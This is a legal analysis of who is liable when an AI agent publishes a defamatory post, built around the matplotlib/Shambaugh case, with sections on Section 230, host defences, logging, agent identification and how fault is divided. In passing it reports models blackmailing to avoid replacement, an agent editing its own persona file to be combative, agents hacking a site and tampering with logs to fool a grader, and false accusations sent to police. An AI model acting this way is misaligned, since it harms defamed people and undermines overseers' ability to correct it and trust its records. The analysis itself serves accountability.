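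A developer would point out that Anthropic constructed the scenario to put the model under pressure and stressed that it did not resemble ordinary use. The threat was also private, and the affair was real within the story, so the models were not spreading falsehoods. The tests therefore make it foreseeable that an agent might act against someone, but they are little evidence that it might libel someone. A plaintiff would add the well-known fact that models invent details. Together, these two behaviors come fairly close to what happened to Shambaugh.

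In 2026 Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had stopped blackmailing in this test. It blamed the earlier behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to preserve itself. Its remedy included training on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, and it found that examples worked better when they also gave good reasons for the behaviour. Anthropic could use this result as evidence of care. A claimant could also use it against a developer whose models still failed the test, because it suggests that an alternative design was available.

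But Haiku 4.5 also sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The blackmail test measures what a model does when someone threatens to replace it. Haiku 4.5 faced no such threat on the police website, where Anthropic says it was probably just producing example content. A perfect score on the test is therefore weak evidence that a model won't send false statements to strangers, and it doesn't justify a developer's decision to let agents post unsupervised.

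A developer sued over a post written in 2027 could hardly say that it had never heard of agents sending things nobody asked for. In November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the police tip and several hacking incidents, and refers to reports that the companies were investigating thousands of cases in which models acted without human intervention. These are allegations, and most concern break-ins rather than false statements.

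Using safety research this way can disadvantage the companies that do it. In *Garcia*, allegations about Google's internal research into the dangers of its models helped the plaintiff argue that Google knew Character.AI was defective. A company that had done no such research would have had fewer such documents. Ordinary negligence law partly corrects for this, because it holds a company to what a reasonable developer would have known, and published results count against all developers. But where a claim requires actual knowledge, the company that did the research is still worse off.

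### Several models and free software

All this assumes Shambaugh could identify whose model wrote the post. The operator switched between models from several providers and has not publicly said which one was running at the time. Yao lists records of such switches among the evidence a court might need. Without them, each developer could say that another company's model was responsible.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), an American case on a similar problem, two hunters carelessly fired toward the plaintiff, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. That rule depended on both hunters having been careless, so Shambaugh would first have to show that every developer on the list had supplied a badly designed model, which is much harder than proving it of one.

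Even a complete record might not show that a single model caused the post. One company's model could have added "Don't stand down" to the persona file, and another's could have written the attack days later with that line in its context. Both might have caused the post. It would be hard to call the first model defective for writing three words that would be harmless in most settings, or the second for following an instruction in a file that its operator had supplied.

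With OpenClaw the program is known, but it is less clear whom to sue. Many people can contribute to an open-source project, and anyone can change their own copy. Strict liability in the United States generally applies to those in the business of selling or distributing products, which may leave out volunteers who give code away. A negligence claim does not require a sale, and a disclaimer in the software's licence would not bind Shambaugh, who never accepted it. But he would have to persuade a court that the programmers owed a duty to strangers. Judge Conway found such a duty in *Garcia* partly because the defendants were in a position to control the risk. OpenClaw's makers controlled the default files and could have built in an approval step, but they could not see the matplotlib agent running or switch it off.

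The maker with the most influence over approval may thus be a group of volunteers, while the developer with the money had no say in whether a person read the post. This division occurs with home-made agents. A dentist might instead buy a finished agent from a company that supplies the model, the software and the computer it runs on. If that agent falsely accused a patient of not paying her bills, she would have only one maker to sue. The company could not blame another firm's model or a volunteer's default settings, and its own records would show what the dentist could switch off.

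## Does the law protect the host, and can others claim the same protection?

GitHub stored the files that made up the agent's blog. It has plenty of money and would be a much easier defendant for Scott Shambaugh to find than an anonymous operator. But in the United States, a host can usually defeat a libel claim over other people's posts by relying on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute. The statute also protects parties other than hosts, so the agent's operator and the model's developer might try to rely on it too.

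### Who supplied the words?

The US Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* (2017) protects any "provider or user of an interactive computer service". Such a service is roughly any system that lets many users reach a server, so a website qualifies. Courts may not treat the provider or user as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". An information content provider is "any person or entity" responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

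GitHub therefore needs somebody else to be responsible for the post. If a person had typed it, that person would be the other provider. With MJ Rathbun's post, the other provider might be the agent itself, the developer whose model generated the text, or the operator who set the agent up.

The agent is the least likely candidate, since "person or entity" most naturally means someone or something that can hold rights and owe duties. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, took a similar approach to the federal hacking law in 2026, holding that a person, not the agentic tool, "accesses" a computer, according to the technology blog Techdirt. But in July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, Claims Journal reports. If enacted, it would make such a firm an entity,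 and a court could treat the firm as the source of its agent's posts.

Without a law of that kind, the words "in part" probably protect GitHub. The operator commissioned the blog, which seems enough to make them partly responsible for what it contained. If a court found that no person or entity was responsible, GitHub would lose its protection because the information would have no other provider. That would be an odd result under a statute that Congress passed to protect hosts, so a judge would have a good reason to find that a person created the post, and the operator is the obvious choice.

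### The host's protection

The leading case on hosts is *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which the Supreme Court of California describes in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*. An unidentified person posted an advertisement on AOL for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, which eventually removed the advertisement, but similar ones appeared. A federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even though it had received his complaint. The court reasoned that if a complaint could make a host liable, the host would have to investigate every complaint, and anyone who disliked a post could create a risk of liability by complaining about it.

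Under this rule, Shambaugh would have no libel claim against GitHub for leaving the post up, even if he had sent GitHub a list of every false statement in it. The tavern owner who ignores defamatory writing on his wall has no such protection.

Suing for something other than libel may not overcome Section 230 immunity. In *Joan Doe v. Snap* (2025), a Delaware court applied the immunity to claims of negligence, defective design and failure to warn, among others, because a man who was not a defendant had created all the content. *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the ruling.

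Protection is less certain for a host that promotes a post. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts several rulings that protect recommendation algorithms with *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that the immunity did not cover TikTok's recommendations to a child. That exception would matter more to a social network that put the attack in strangers' feeds than to GitHub, which stored a blog and displayed a link to it.

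Hosts may also have to spend more to use their protection. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge refuses it immunity. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will face long, costly lawsuits as a result. The ruling gives a small host a reason to delete an agent's post or settle, though it doesn't make the host liable for the post.

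### What counts as helping to create a post?

A website can host some of its content and create the rest. The leading case, *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), involved a site that matched people with spare rooms to people looking for one. The site made subscribers state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and choose their preferences from menus. Fair housing groups sued over discrimination. Chief Judge Kozinski held that a site loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what is allegedly unlawful about the content, a rule lawyers call the material-contribution test.

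The site had no immunity for the compulsory questions or the profiles it built from the answers, but it kept its immunity for an open box where subscribers could write whatever they liked. The site also argued that subscribers were responsible for their profiles because they took the last step before publication. Kozinski replied that pushing the last button before a film appears doesn't make a projectionist its sole producer. The same reply could be made to a developer or an operator who points out that the agent ran the command that published the post.

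### Can the operator claim to be only a user?

Individuals have successfully claimed protection as "users" before. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, Ilena Rosenthal received an article by Tim Bolen that accused a doctor of stalking a radio producer, and she posted it to two online newsgroups. The court held that she was immune as a user, whether or not she knew the article was defamatory. The doctor could recover only from "the original source of the statement".

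The matplotlib operator could argue that they too were only a user and that the false words came from someone else. They could hardly name the agent as the source, because it is not a person or entity, but they could name the developer. The more firmly courts hold that developers create their models' output, the easier it is for an operator to claim that they merely passed it on.

The operator could also use the material-contribution test. A libel is unlawful because it is false and damaging, and the operator supplied a blog and a combative persona file but apparently no false facts. The operator might compare the blog to the open text box on the roommate site.

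The comparison is weak because the people who filled in that box were users with their own purposes, while the agent had no purpose apart from the operator's project. The test also defines only what it means to "develop" information, but the statute applies equally to anyone who helps create it. If software is the instrument of the person who runs it, the operator created the post and the test is unnecessary. Rosenthal, by contrast, had not commissioned Bolen's article or set up a machine to write it.

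Courts also have a practical reason to reject the defence. If it succeeded, the operator would remain immune even after learning that the post was false and leaving it up. Shambaugh would then have to sue a developer that had never heard of him.

The defence is much stronger when an agent only repeats what a stranger supplied. When an impostor wrote an accusation and got the agent Ash to email it to all its contacts, Ash's owner was in roughly Rosenthal's position. The immunity would probably cover the impostor's words, but not any details the model added.

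### Is a model's output the developer's own content?

Most scholars doubt that Section 230 protects developers from liability for what their models generate. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that the statute will not protect new content a model generates, but may protect output that reuses information from the user's prompt. Eugene Volokh also thinks AI-generated content falls outside the statute, as he explains in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Chris Cox, who helped write the law, agrees, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026).

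One opposing argument, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is that ChatGPT is "entirely driven by third-party input" because it responds to a user's prompt with patterns from other people's text. Two federal trial courts have protected search engines' automatic suggestions on similar grounds. The statute also covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which is a little like what a language model does.

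But picking and digesting content is different from inventing it. Human writers also learn from other people's text, and nobody treats their books as the work of the writers they have read. A lawyer for Robby Starbuck, writing in the Daily Journal, adds that the argument should fail if the false information didn't exist before the chatbot produced it. The details the matplotlib agent made up seem to fit that description.

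The most useful recent ruling, *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), is about advertisements that lured Facebook and Instagram users into a Chinese stock fraud. The scammers had allegedly used Meta's AI tool to turn their ideas into finished text and images. Meta said the advertisements were the scammers' content. In March, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, reasoning that the scammers had inspired the language but it was "still the creation of Meta". *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on Tushnet's blog, explains that by this reasoning both the scammers and Meta could have provided the same advertisement.

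On the same day, the judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case whose plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. The two rulings distinguish fairly clearly between distributing words and generating them. In *Bouck*, however, the judge considered only what the plaintiffs had alleged, and in June dismissed that case too, because federal securities law barred the claims. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, covers all three decisions.

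It would help a developer in the matplotlib case little to point out that Meta ran the website as well as the tool. The judge relied on Meta's part in generating the words, and a developer that only supplies a model still helps generate them. The makers of OpenClaw have a better case for immunity because their program passed the text along without composing it. But a claim that they should have built in an approval step is about their own design, and a court would have to decide whether it was really an attempt to hold them liable for the post.

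AI companies have often avoided asking courts to rule on Section 230. Google's motion in the Starbuck case relied on damages, publication and actual malice, and Judge Adams did not discuss Section 230. Character.AI didn't raise it in the Garcia case either, according to Fortune (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that companies avoid the question because they can often win on other grounds without risking a bad precedent.

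Congress could settle the question. Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023 would have excluded generative AI from Section 230 immunity. Another federal bill, mentioned in an analysis by the California State Assembly, would end Section 230 altogether after two years. Neither bill appears to have become law.

### Protection that depends on notice

EU law gives hosts weaker protection. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material stored at a user's request as long as it doesn't know about the material. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access. A complaint gives the host this knowledge if a careful host could see from it that the material is illegal without a detailed legal examination.

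That condition can be hard for a libel victim to meet. GitHub's staff couldn't tell from the post alone whether a detail about Shambaugh was false, so a bare denial might not be enough. But a patient whose dentist's agent falsely accused her of not paying her bills could attach the receipts.

The operator can't use Article 6 because they were not storing the post for anyone else. Article 6 is also a poor fit for developers. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) quotes an argument that people who request information from a model "can hardly be said to provide this information". If the user didn't provide the words, the developer isn't merely storing them for the user.

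Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 is one of two relevant defences in the United Kingdom. It protects someone who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement, took reasonable care, and had no reason to believe that they were contributing to a libel. The defence is not limited to hosts, so an operator might argue that a program was the author. But an "editor" includes anyone with responsibility for the decision to publish, which describes the operator fairly well. An operator who told the agent to reply without asking first would also find it hard to show reasonable care.

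Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 protects a website operator that did not post the defamatory statement. The victim can defeat this defence by showing that they couldn't identify the poster well enough to sue, that they sent the operator a proper notice, and that the operator failed to follow the prescribed procedure. The operator normally has 48 hours to forward the complaint to the poster, who then has five days to reply. A poster who wants the statement to stay up must give the operator a name and postal address. If the poster doesn't reply adequately, the operator must remove the statement to keep its defence.

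An agent with access to its account's email might answer the complaint itself and refuse to have the post removed. But it would have to supply its owner's details, and the website must treat a reply with an obviously false name or address as no reply. An owner who wanted to stay anonymous to the website would therefore lose the post.

### When the host runs the agent

On X, one person can post a fake video and another can ask xAI's chatbot Grok whether it is real. Grok's answer may appear on the same page as the video. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, argues that X has a strong claim to immunity for the video but a much weaker one for the answer, which is new information from the company's own system.

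X's legal position is stronger if Grok only repeats the user's words or shows an existing news report than if it adds an accusation. Villanueva cites *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which a federal appeals court allowed claims to proceed because the defendant had allegedly made public records inaccurate through its own processing. No court has yet given a clear rule for a chatbot built into a social network. Two lawsuits filed against xAI in early 2026 over sexual images that Grok produced could lead to one.

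A company might try to keep its immunity by running the website and the agent through separate subsidiaries. The subsidiary running the website could then argue that the words came from "another" entity. That might protect it, but the subsidiary that ran the agent would still be exposed to liability, and the victim would go uncompensated only if that subsidiary couldn't pay.

The notice-based defences don't fit Grok's replies well either. The EU rule requires that content be stored at a user's request, which is not simply what X does with these replies. Under the 2013 Act, X would struggle to prove that it did not post them. The Hamburg court that ruled against xAI over Grok's false claim about Campact treated the reply as the company's own statement. The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own systems, but this duty does not itself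 compensate someone defamed by a reply.

### What a victim can get from a host

Removal is often the quickest remedy, and most hosts will consider a complaint under their own terms of service. In the United States, they can generally refuse to remove the content. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, but California's Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected Yelp from an order to delete them. In England, a court that has given judgment for a claimant can order the website to remove the statement.

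A victim should ask for the records before asking for removal, because deleting an account may also delete the evidence. A host can instead hide the post and save a private copy, along with its login records and the account's history. A host that isn't a party to a lawsuit may have no general duty to save these records, so the victim may need to follow the request quickly with a court order.

Section 230 doesn't usually prevent a court from ordering a host to identify an account holder, because the order doesn't treat the host as the publisher. An American plaintiff can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask for a subpoena. To protect anonymous speakers, the Delaware decision *Doe v. Cahill* (2005) requires the plaintiff to try to notify the poster and produce enough evidence to support the claim. English courts can make a similar order, called a Norwich Pharmacal order, against someone who was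 involved in another person's wrongdoing.

GitHub could probably supply an email address and the internet addresses the agent connected from. It is unlikely to have the operator's private instructions or know which model wrote the post, because OpenClaw ran on the operator's own machine.

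## How can anyone prove who was behind a post?

Even if GitHub's records led to the matplotlib operator, a court would need proof of what the operator had told the agent to do. In an American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not. English courts apply the same standard and call it the balance of probabilities. A rule that makes people liable for ordering a post is therefore of little use to a victim who can't prove the order.

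### Shambaugh's odds

In *The Operator Came Forward*, Scott Shambaugh estimated the odds of three explanations for the attack on him. He put the chance at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction, review or approval, and at 20% that the operator ordered it, or expected it and approved it. He gave the remaining 5% to a person having written the post or prompted a chatbot for it, with no agent involved.

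His evidence that the agent acted alone includes its 59 hours of continuous activity, during which it researched him and published posts of about 1,000 words back to back, too quickly for a person working by hand. The posts have the dashes, bold type and short lead-in questions common in AI writing, while the operator's later statement is rambling and has spelling mistakes. The statement also has curly apostrophes where the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggests that someone wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in.

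Most of this evidence concerns who wrote the words, though, and an agent ordered to attack Shambaugh would also have written quickly and with straight apostrophes. The style is strong evidence against a human author but hardly helps to distinguish an agent acting alone from one that a person directed. Shambaugh has to rely on conduct to make that distinction. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a trolling motive, and the attack stayed up after the apology, as if nobody was monitoring the blog. The operator also came forward and denied directing the attack. The persona file helps to explain the attack, and the copy the agent posted matches the operator's except for several missing lines at the end.

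But nobody has verified the operator's story, and the persona file may be an invention. The operator waited six days to come forward and could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story began to spread on the forum Hacker News. That would suggest a motive if the operator created it, but Shambaugh thinks an opportunist is more likely. As evidence that a human may have posed as an AI, he cites the lack of any earlier attack of this kind and the study of humans posing as bots on Moltbook.

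In his third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but the plot turned out to be useless as evidence of who was behind it. The agent was often replying to other people, so the pattern mostly reflected when American users were active.

He also divides the 75% into two versions, without giving separate odds. Either the operator wrote a combative persona file, or the agent made the file combative by editing it. He suspects a mixture, with the operator supplying several lines and the agent adding others.

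### Three rules and one set of odds

The table shows when a person would be liable under three possible rules if a court accepted these figures. In the table, *x* is the unknown share of the 75 points in which the operator wrote the combative file.

| What happened | Odds (%) | Liable only for ordering, approving or writing the post | Liable for combative instructions too | Liable for setting the agent running |
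|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted alone; operator made the file combative | *x* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent acted alone; its own edits made the file combative | 75 − *x* | No | No | Yes |
| Operator ordered or approved the attack | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A human posed as an AI | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the author |
| Total in the victim's favour | | 25 | 25 + *x* | 100 |

If the rule requires an order or approval, the claim fails at 25%. Adding liability for combative instructions helps only if 25 + *x* is more than 50, so *x* must be more than 25, which is a third of the 75 points. If the operator wrote only part of the file, a court would also have to decide how many of the combative lines the operator must have written. If the rule holds whoever started the agent responsible, the claim succeeds on every version. A negligence claim over the lack of review also doesn't depend on who wrote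 the file, but the court would have to find that skipping review was careless.

These are one victim's estimates, based partly on statements by the person he might sue. They are reliable only if he has thought of every possibility, and the table holds only if a court may add the probabilities of mutually exclusive versions of events. The result for the rule about orders is fairly robust, since Shambaugh's 75% would have to fall below 50% to change it. The result for combative instructions could easily change with slightly different estimates.

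Courts are also wary of deciding cases on probability alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver blamed a bus company for a crash mainly because it had the only licence to run a bus line on that street. Massachusetts' highest court held that mathematical odds in the driver's favour were not enough. Shambaugh has better evidence because it concerns the particular agent, but a judge would want to examine that evidence rather than his percentages.

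### Which records would settle the matter?

An agent should in principle be easier to investigate than a human employee. As Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), its designers can make it record its own activity automatically and in detail. In the matplotlib case, five kinds of record would answer most of the open questions:

- the operator's prompts, which would show whether anyone ordered an attack;
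- the tool calls and their times, which would show whether a message from the operator came shortly before the command that published the post;
- any approvals, which would show whether the operator saw a draft;
- the history of the persona file, which would show who added "Don't stand down";
- the model in use at each step, which would identify the developer.

Most of these records would be on the operator's virtual machine. The companies that supplied the models may have a second copy, which could be more valuable because the operator can't alter it. The model receives the persona file with each request, so a full log should show what the file contained at the time. If "Don't stand down" appears in the file one day but not the day before, and the model's output in between contains a command that adds the line, the agent wrote it.

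That copy may not last long. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that companies offer some customers access to models without logging, or let them delete the logs after a certain time. Google's no-logging option at the time kept records for 72 hours, less than the six days the matplotlib operator took to come forward. The operator had also switched between providers, so each would have had only part of the record.

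The operator's copy is easy to lose or fake. Deleting the virtual machine would destroy it, and anyone with access can rewrite a plain-text persona file. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history, but the operator published only one version. Shambaugh had also asked anyone claiming to own the agent to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sensible test of who controls the account now, but it doesn't establish that person's real name or who was in charge on the day of the attack.

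Agents can interfere with records too, so a log that an agent can edit is poor evidence of what it did. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) describes an incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with their own records to fool an automated grader.

Yao therefore wants logs to be tamper-evident, so that any change leaves a trace. One common method adds a short code, called a hash, to each entry, computed from that entry and the previous hash. Changing an old entry then makes the later hashes wrong. But someone who controls the whole machine could recompute them all to hide the change, unless an outsider keeps a copy of the latest hash. No method can recover an event that the software never recorded.

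### Should missing logs count against someone?

Yao proposes that the developer or deployer who controls the logging must preserve the prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and system state. If logs are missing or selective, a court could treat that as evidence of a defective design. It could also assume that the missing records would have hurt the party who should have kept them (an adverse inference), or shift the burden of proof to that party. Yao is concerned that the party most likely to face liability also controls the main evidence. In the Philadelphia case, for example, almost everything the public knows about why Claude sent the false murder tip comes from Anthropic.

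American courts already penalise the destruction of evidence, but less broadly than Yao's rules would. A federal judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party meant to deprive the other side of them. The duty to preserve evidence usually begins only when someone can reasonably expect a lawsuit. An operator who never switched logging on would generally escape a penalty under current rules, but not under Yao's.

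Under a rule about orders, shifting the burden of proof to the operator would not change the result in the matplotlib case. The operator would have to prove that they probably did not order, approve or write the attack, and Shambaugh's estimate of a 75% chance that the agent acted alone would be enough. An adverse inference from missing logs could change those odds. But because the odds start at 75 to 25, logs would have to be more than three times as likely to be missing if a person was behind the attack as if the agent acted alone to outweigh this estimate. That is hard to believe of a hobbyist, since people often fail to keep logs out of carelessness. Shambaugh also already took some account of the lack of records outside GitHub when estimating the odds.

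The inference is weak evidence of what happened here. It is easier to defend as an incentive, because people will keep better logs if missing ones can lose them a case. Using it against a dentist who bought a finished agent and had no say in what the software recorded would be unfair, but Yao's version would apply to the supplier instead. That version is harder to apply to OpenClaw, because its makers decide what the program saves by default and each operator decides whether to keep it.

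### A number plate for agents

Logs can show what an operator did, but the victim first has to find the operator. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the link between an AI's actions and a human "thin identity". The model's name doesn't provide this link. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), two agents run on the same release of a model, so they share any identifier based on that release. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) instead proposes identifiers for individual instances, such as one chat session.

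*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent could be traceable without its owner's name being public. Someone would verify a person's or company's identity and link it to the agent, much as a registry links a car's number plate to a driver. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it when necessary, such as for a lawsuit.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed version from a workshop in August 2026. The agent would register with a third party that knows who is responsible for it, and would receive a pseudonymous identifier to show to websites. A website could ignore the identifier, check that it exists or ask for more information. The name of whoever is responsible could stay with a neutral third party, which would release it only through due process of law if the agent caused harm.

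If GitHub had required such an identifier, Shambaugh could have used a court order to get the operator's name from whoever held it. He would then have known whom to sue, but his odds of 75, 20 and 5 would have stayed the same. The identifier might be all the evidence he needed about the operator's role if the rule held whoever started the agent responsible, but he would also need the logs if the rule depended on orders or combative instructions.

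Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an agent risks liability, and so has a reason to make its actions hard to trace. People can steal identifiers, or strip them out if they are only metadata attached to a text. An agent can also use a website the way a human would. The matplotlib agent worked through the same command-line tool as human programmers, so GitHub might have had to ask all of them to prove they were human. A task can also pass through several agents from different companies, which is why Srinivasan (2026) wants lawmakers to require records that track the task from one agent to the next.

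All this puts privacy at risk. If an agent handles someone's email, shopping and writing, its logs are close to a record of that person's life, and Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that governments or companies could use such logs for surveillance. In a 2025 paper, they added that losing anonymity could deter whistleblowers. A nurse who has an agent publish evidence of unsafe treatment at her hospital would have to trust the registry to keep her name from hackers and the hospital.

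The 2024 paper suggests collecting less information about low-risk activities and releasing identifiable records only for a compelling reason, perhaps with an independent adjudicator's approval. As an alternative to compulsory identifiers, it suggests that courts consider whether people who run their own agents followed the standards when deciding their liability. This alternative seems proportionate for a blog about software, but an operator whom nobody can find has little reason to worry about liability.

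No system for identifying agents is in general use yet. In August 2026, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service project in November. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that identifying agents was still a recurring problem at a recent internet standards meeting in San Francisco.

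### When there is nobody to find

Without an identifier, a victim depends on what the host and the internet provider can supply. Internet addresses can change, and several people may share one, so a good lead may identify only a household or a rented server. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. If he identified a suspect, the operator's statement would become valuable, because in it the operator admits to setting up the blog and not reading the post. He would still have to prove that the suspect wrote the statement. Until then, he has no one to collect damages from, even under the rule that succeeds on every version.

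An agent might also have no known owner. In the paper excerpted by Marginal Revolution, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that five legal doctrines, including negligence and strict liability, all fail for agents with no identifiable developer or deployer, because there is nobody to bear responsibility. Her solution borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships and drones, and includes registering agents, tracing them for as long as they exist and being able to suspend them.

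Arbel and colleagues propose companies that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. Such a company would act in law only when an AI presented the company's digital certificate. This suits contracts, since the other party can refuse to sign without a certificate. It does less for libel, because a false accusation can ruin someone's reputation whether or not the agent that posted it had a certificate.

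Lopez contrasts the Hugging Face case, in which California knew to sue OpenAI because the agents belonged to it, with an imaginary agent called Lucy, which copies itself to a rented server and pays the rent from a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls. Nobody has yet documented such an agent. A person or company would still have started Lucy, so the difficulty at first would be proving who did. But once Lucy had spent years copying and editing itself, a court that knew who started it might still find the link to a particular post too remote. The victim's best hope might then be the company that rents out the server, which could at least switch it off.

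## How should responsibility be divided?

A victim who can't find an agent's operator must recover from someone else or bear the loss. The victim might receive full compensation or nothing, depending on how the law divides responsibility among the remaining parties.

### One claim under five rules

Suppose an agent falsely writes on an anonymous blog that a wedding photographer cancelled at the last minute and kept the couple's deposit. She loses $40,000 in bookings, and a court values her distress and the injury to her reputation at another $60,000. The court assigns 60% of the fault to the operator, whom nobody can find, for letting the agent post without anyone reading the text first. It assigns 25% to the software maker for leaving out an approval step and 15% to the model's developer for careless training.

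Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any liable party, which can then claim contributions from the others. Section 1431.2 of California's Civil Code applies joint liability to economic losses, such as lost bookings, and several liability to non-economic losses, which include injury to reputation.

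| Rule | Software maker pays | Developer pays | Photographer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the operator is liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Each party pays its own share | $25,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| California's combination | $40,000 | $24,000 | $64,000 |
| Joint liability | $62,500 | $37,500 | $100,000 |
| Strict liability for the developer | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Where liability is joint, the table assumes the software maker and the developer split the operator's share in proportion to their own fault, 25 to 15. If the software maker is a group of volunteers with no money, the photographer receives only $15,000 under several liability and $49,000 in California. Joint liability still gives her $100,000, but all of it comes from a developer that was 15% at fault. That is harsh on the developer, but somebody has to bear the operator's share, and the photographer wasn't at fault.

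Many states have limited joint liability because of results like this. Texas, for example, generally applies it only to a defendant with more than half the fault, so the photographer would receive $40,000 there.

The figures in every row but the first also depend on her proving a claim against the makers. A court might well find that neither maker published the post or owed her a duty. Joint liability would then not help her, because it only lets a victim collect from parties who are already liable.

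### The operator answers for every post

The simplest rule would make whoever set the agent running liable for everything it posts. The Hamburg court came close to this when it held xAI responsible for Grok's reply because xAI ran the account. Ayres and Balkin compare a program's user to a principal, which suggests a similar rule.

The main attraction of this rule is that a court wouldn't have to work out what happened inside the agent. It wouldn't matter who wrote "Don't stand down" in the matplotlib agent's persona file, or whether the operator had seen the draft. The rule also puts the cost on the person who chose to have a blog and could have read the posts.

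Holding the operator liable would be unfair to a dentist whose agent accuses a patient because of a defect that nobody could have discovered. But the dentist might recover the money from the company that supplied the agent, and a legislature could add a defence for operators who took reasonable care. The photographer's problem is harder to solve. If only operators are liable, they have a strong reason to stay anonymous, and the victims of operators who can't be identified get nothing.

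The rule also gives the makers little reason to improve their products. Operators might demand a better approval step if they expected to pay damages for libel, but those who expect never to be found may prefer an agent that doesn't stop to ask for approval.

### Strict liability for the developer

Others would hold the developer liable no matter how careful it was. An article in Tech Policy Press compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste. American law classifies such activities as ultrahazardous and holds those who carry them out strictly liable, because a serious risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care.

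The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, recommends this kind of liability only for the most advanced general-purpose systems. For somewhat less capable systems, it wants courts to presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer proves otherwise. It also wants joint liability for harms from advanced systems, and wants Congress to clarify that Section 230 doesn't protect their providers.

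The comparison with dynamite doesn't fit an agent's blog very well. Blasters can't remove the risk of flying debris by being careful, but an operator can remove much of the risk of libel by reading a post and checking its claims. A stronger reason for making developers liable is that they are usually easier to find than operators and have more money. They can also spread the cost among their customers. If one agent in 10,000 causes a $100,000 claim each year, the average cost is $10 per agent per year.

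However, a victim would still have to identify the developer. Scott Shambaugh might not be able to do that, because the operator in the matplotlib case used several companies' models. The presumption of negligence wouldn't help identify the developer, because it concerns how careful a developer was, not whether its model was involved.

The First Amendment is another obstacle to strict liability, because it requires fault for libels on matters of public concern and Congress can't change that by statute. The photographer's dispute over a deposit may be private enough for strict liability to be constitutional, but a false accusation against a senator would not be.

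### Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on the party who could have avoided it most cheaply. Mukherjee and Chang similarly propose placing responsibility on whoever was best able to manage the risk. This approach is appealing because it encourages precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

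Suppose the software maker could have prevented the photographer's $100,000 loss by spending $30,000 on an approval step. If only the operator is liable, the maker pays nothing for leaving the step out. Under several liability it pays $25,000, which is less than the step costs. Under joint liability it pays $62,500, so building the step becomes worthwhile. Several liability therefore gives makers too little reason to take care when operators often disappear, even though it may divide the blame accurately.

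Strict liability for the developer would work less directly. The software maker would again pay nothing, but the developer could refuse to supply its model to agent software that lacks an approval step. It couldn't do this with a model that anyone can download and run, unless people obeyed its licence.

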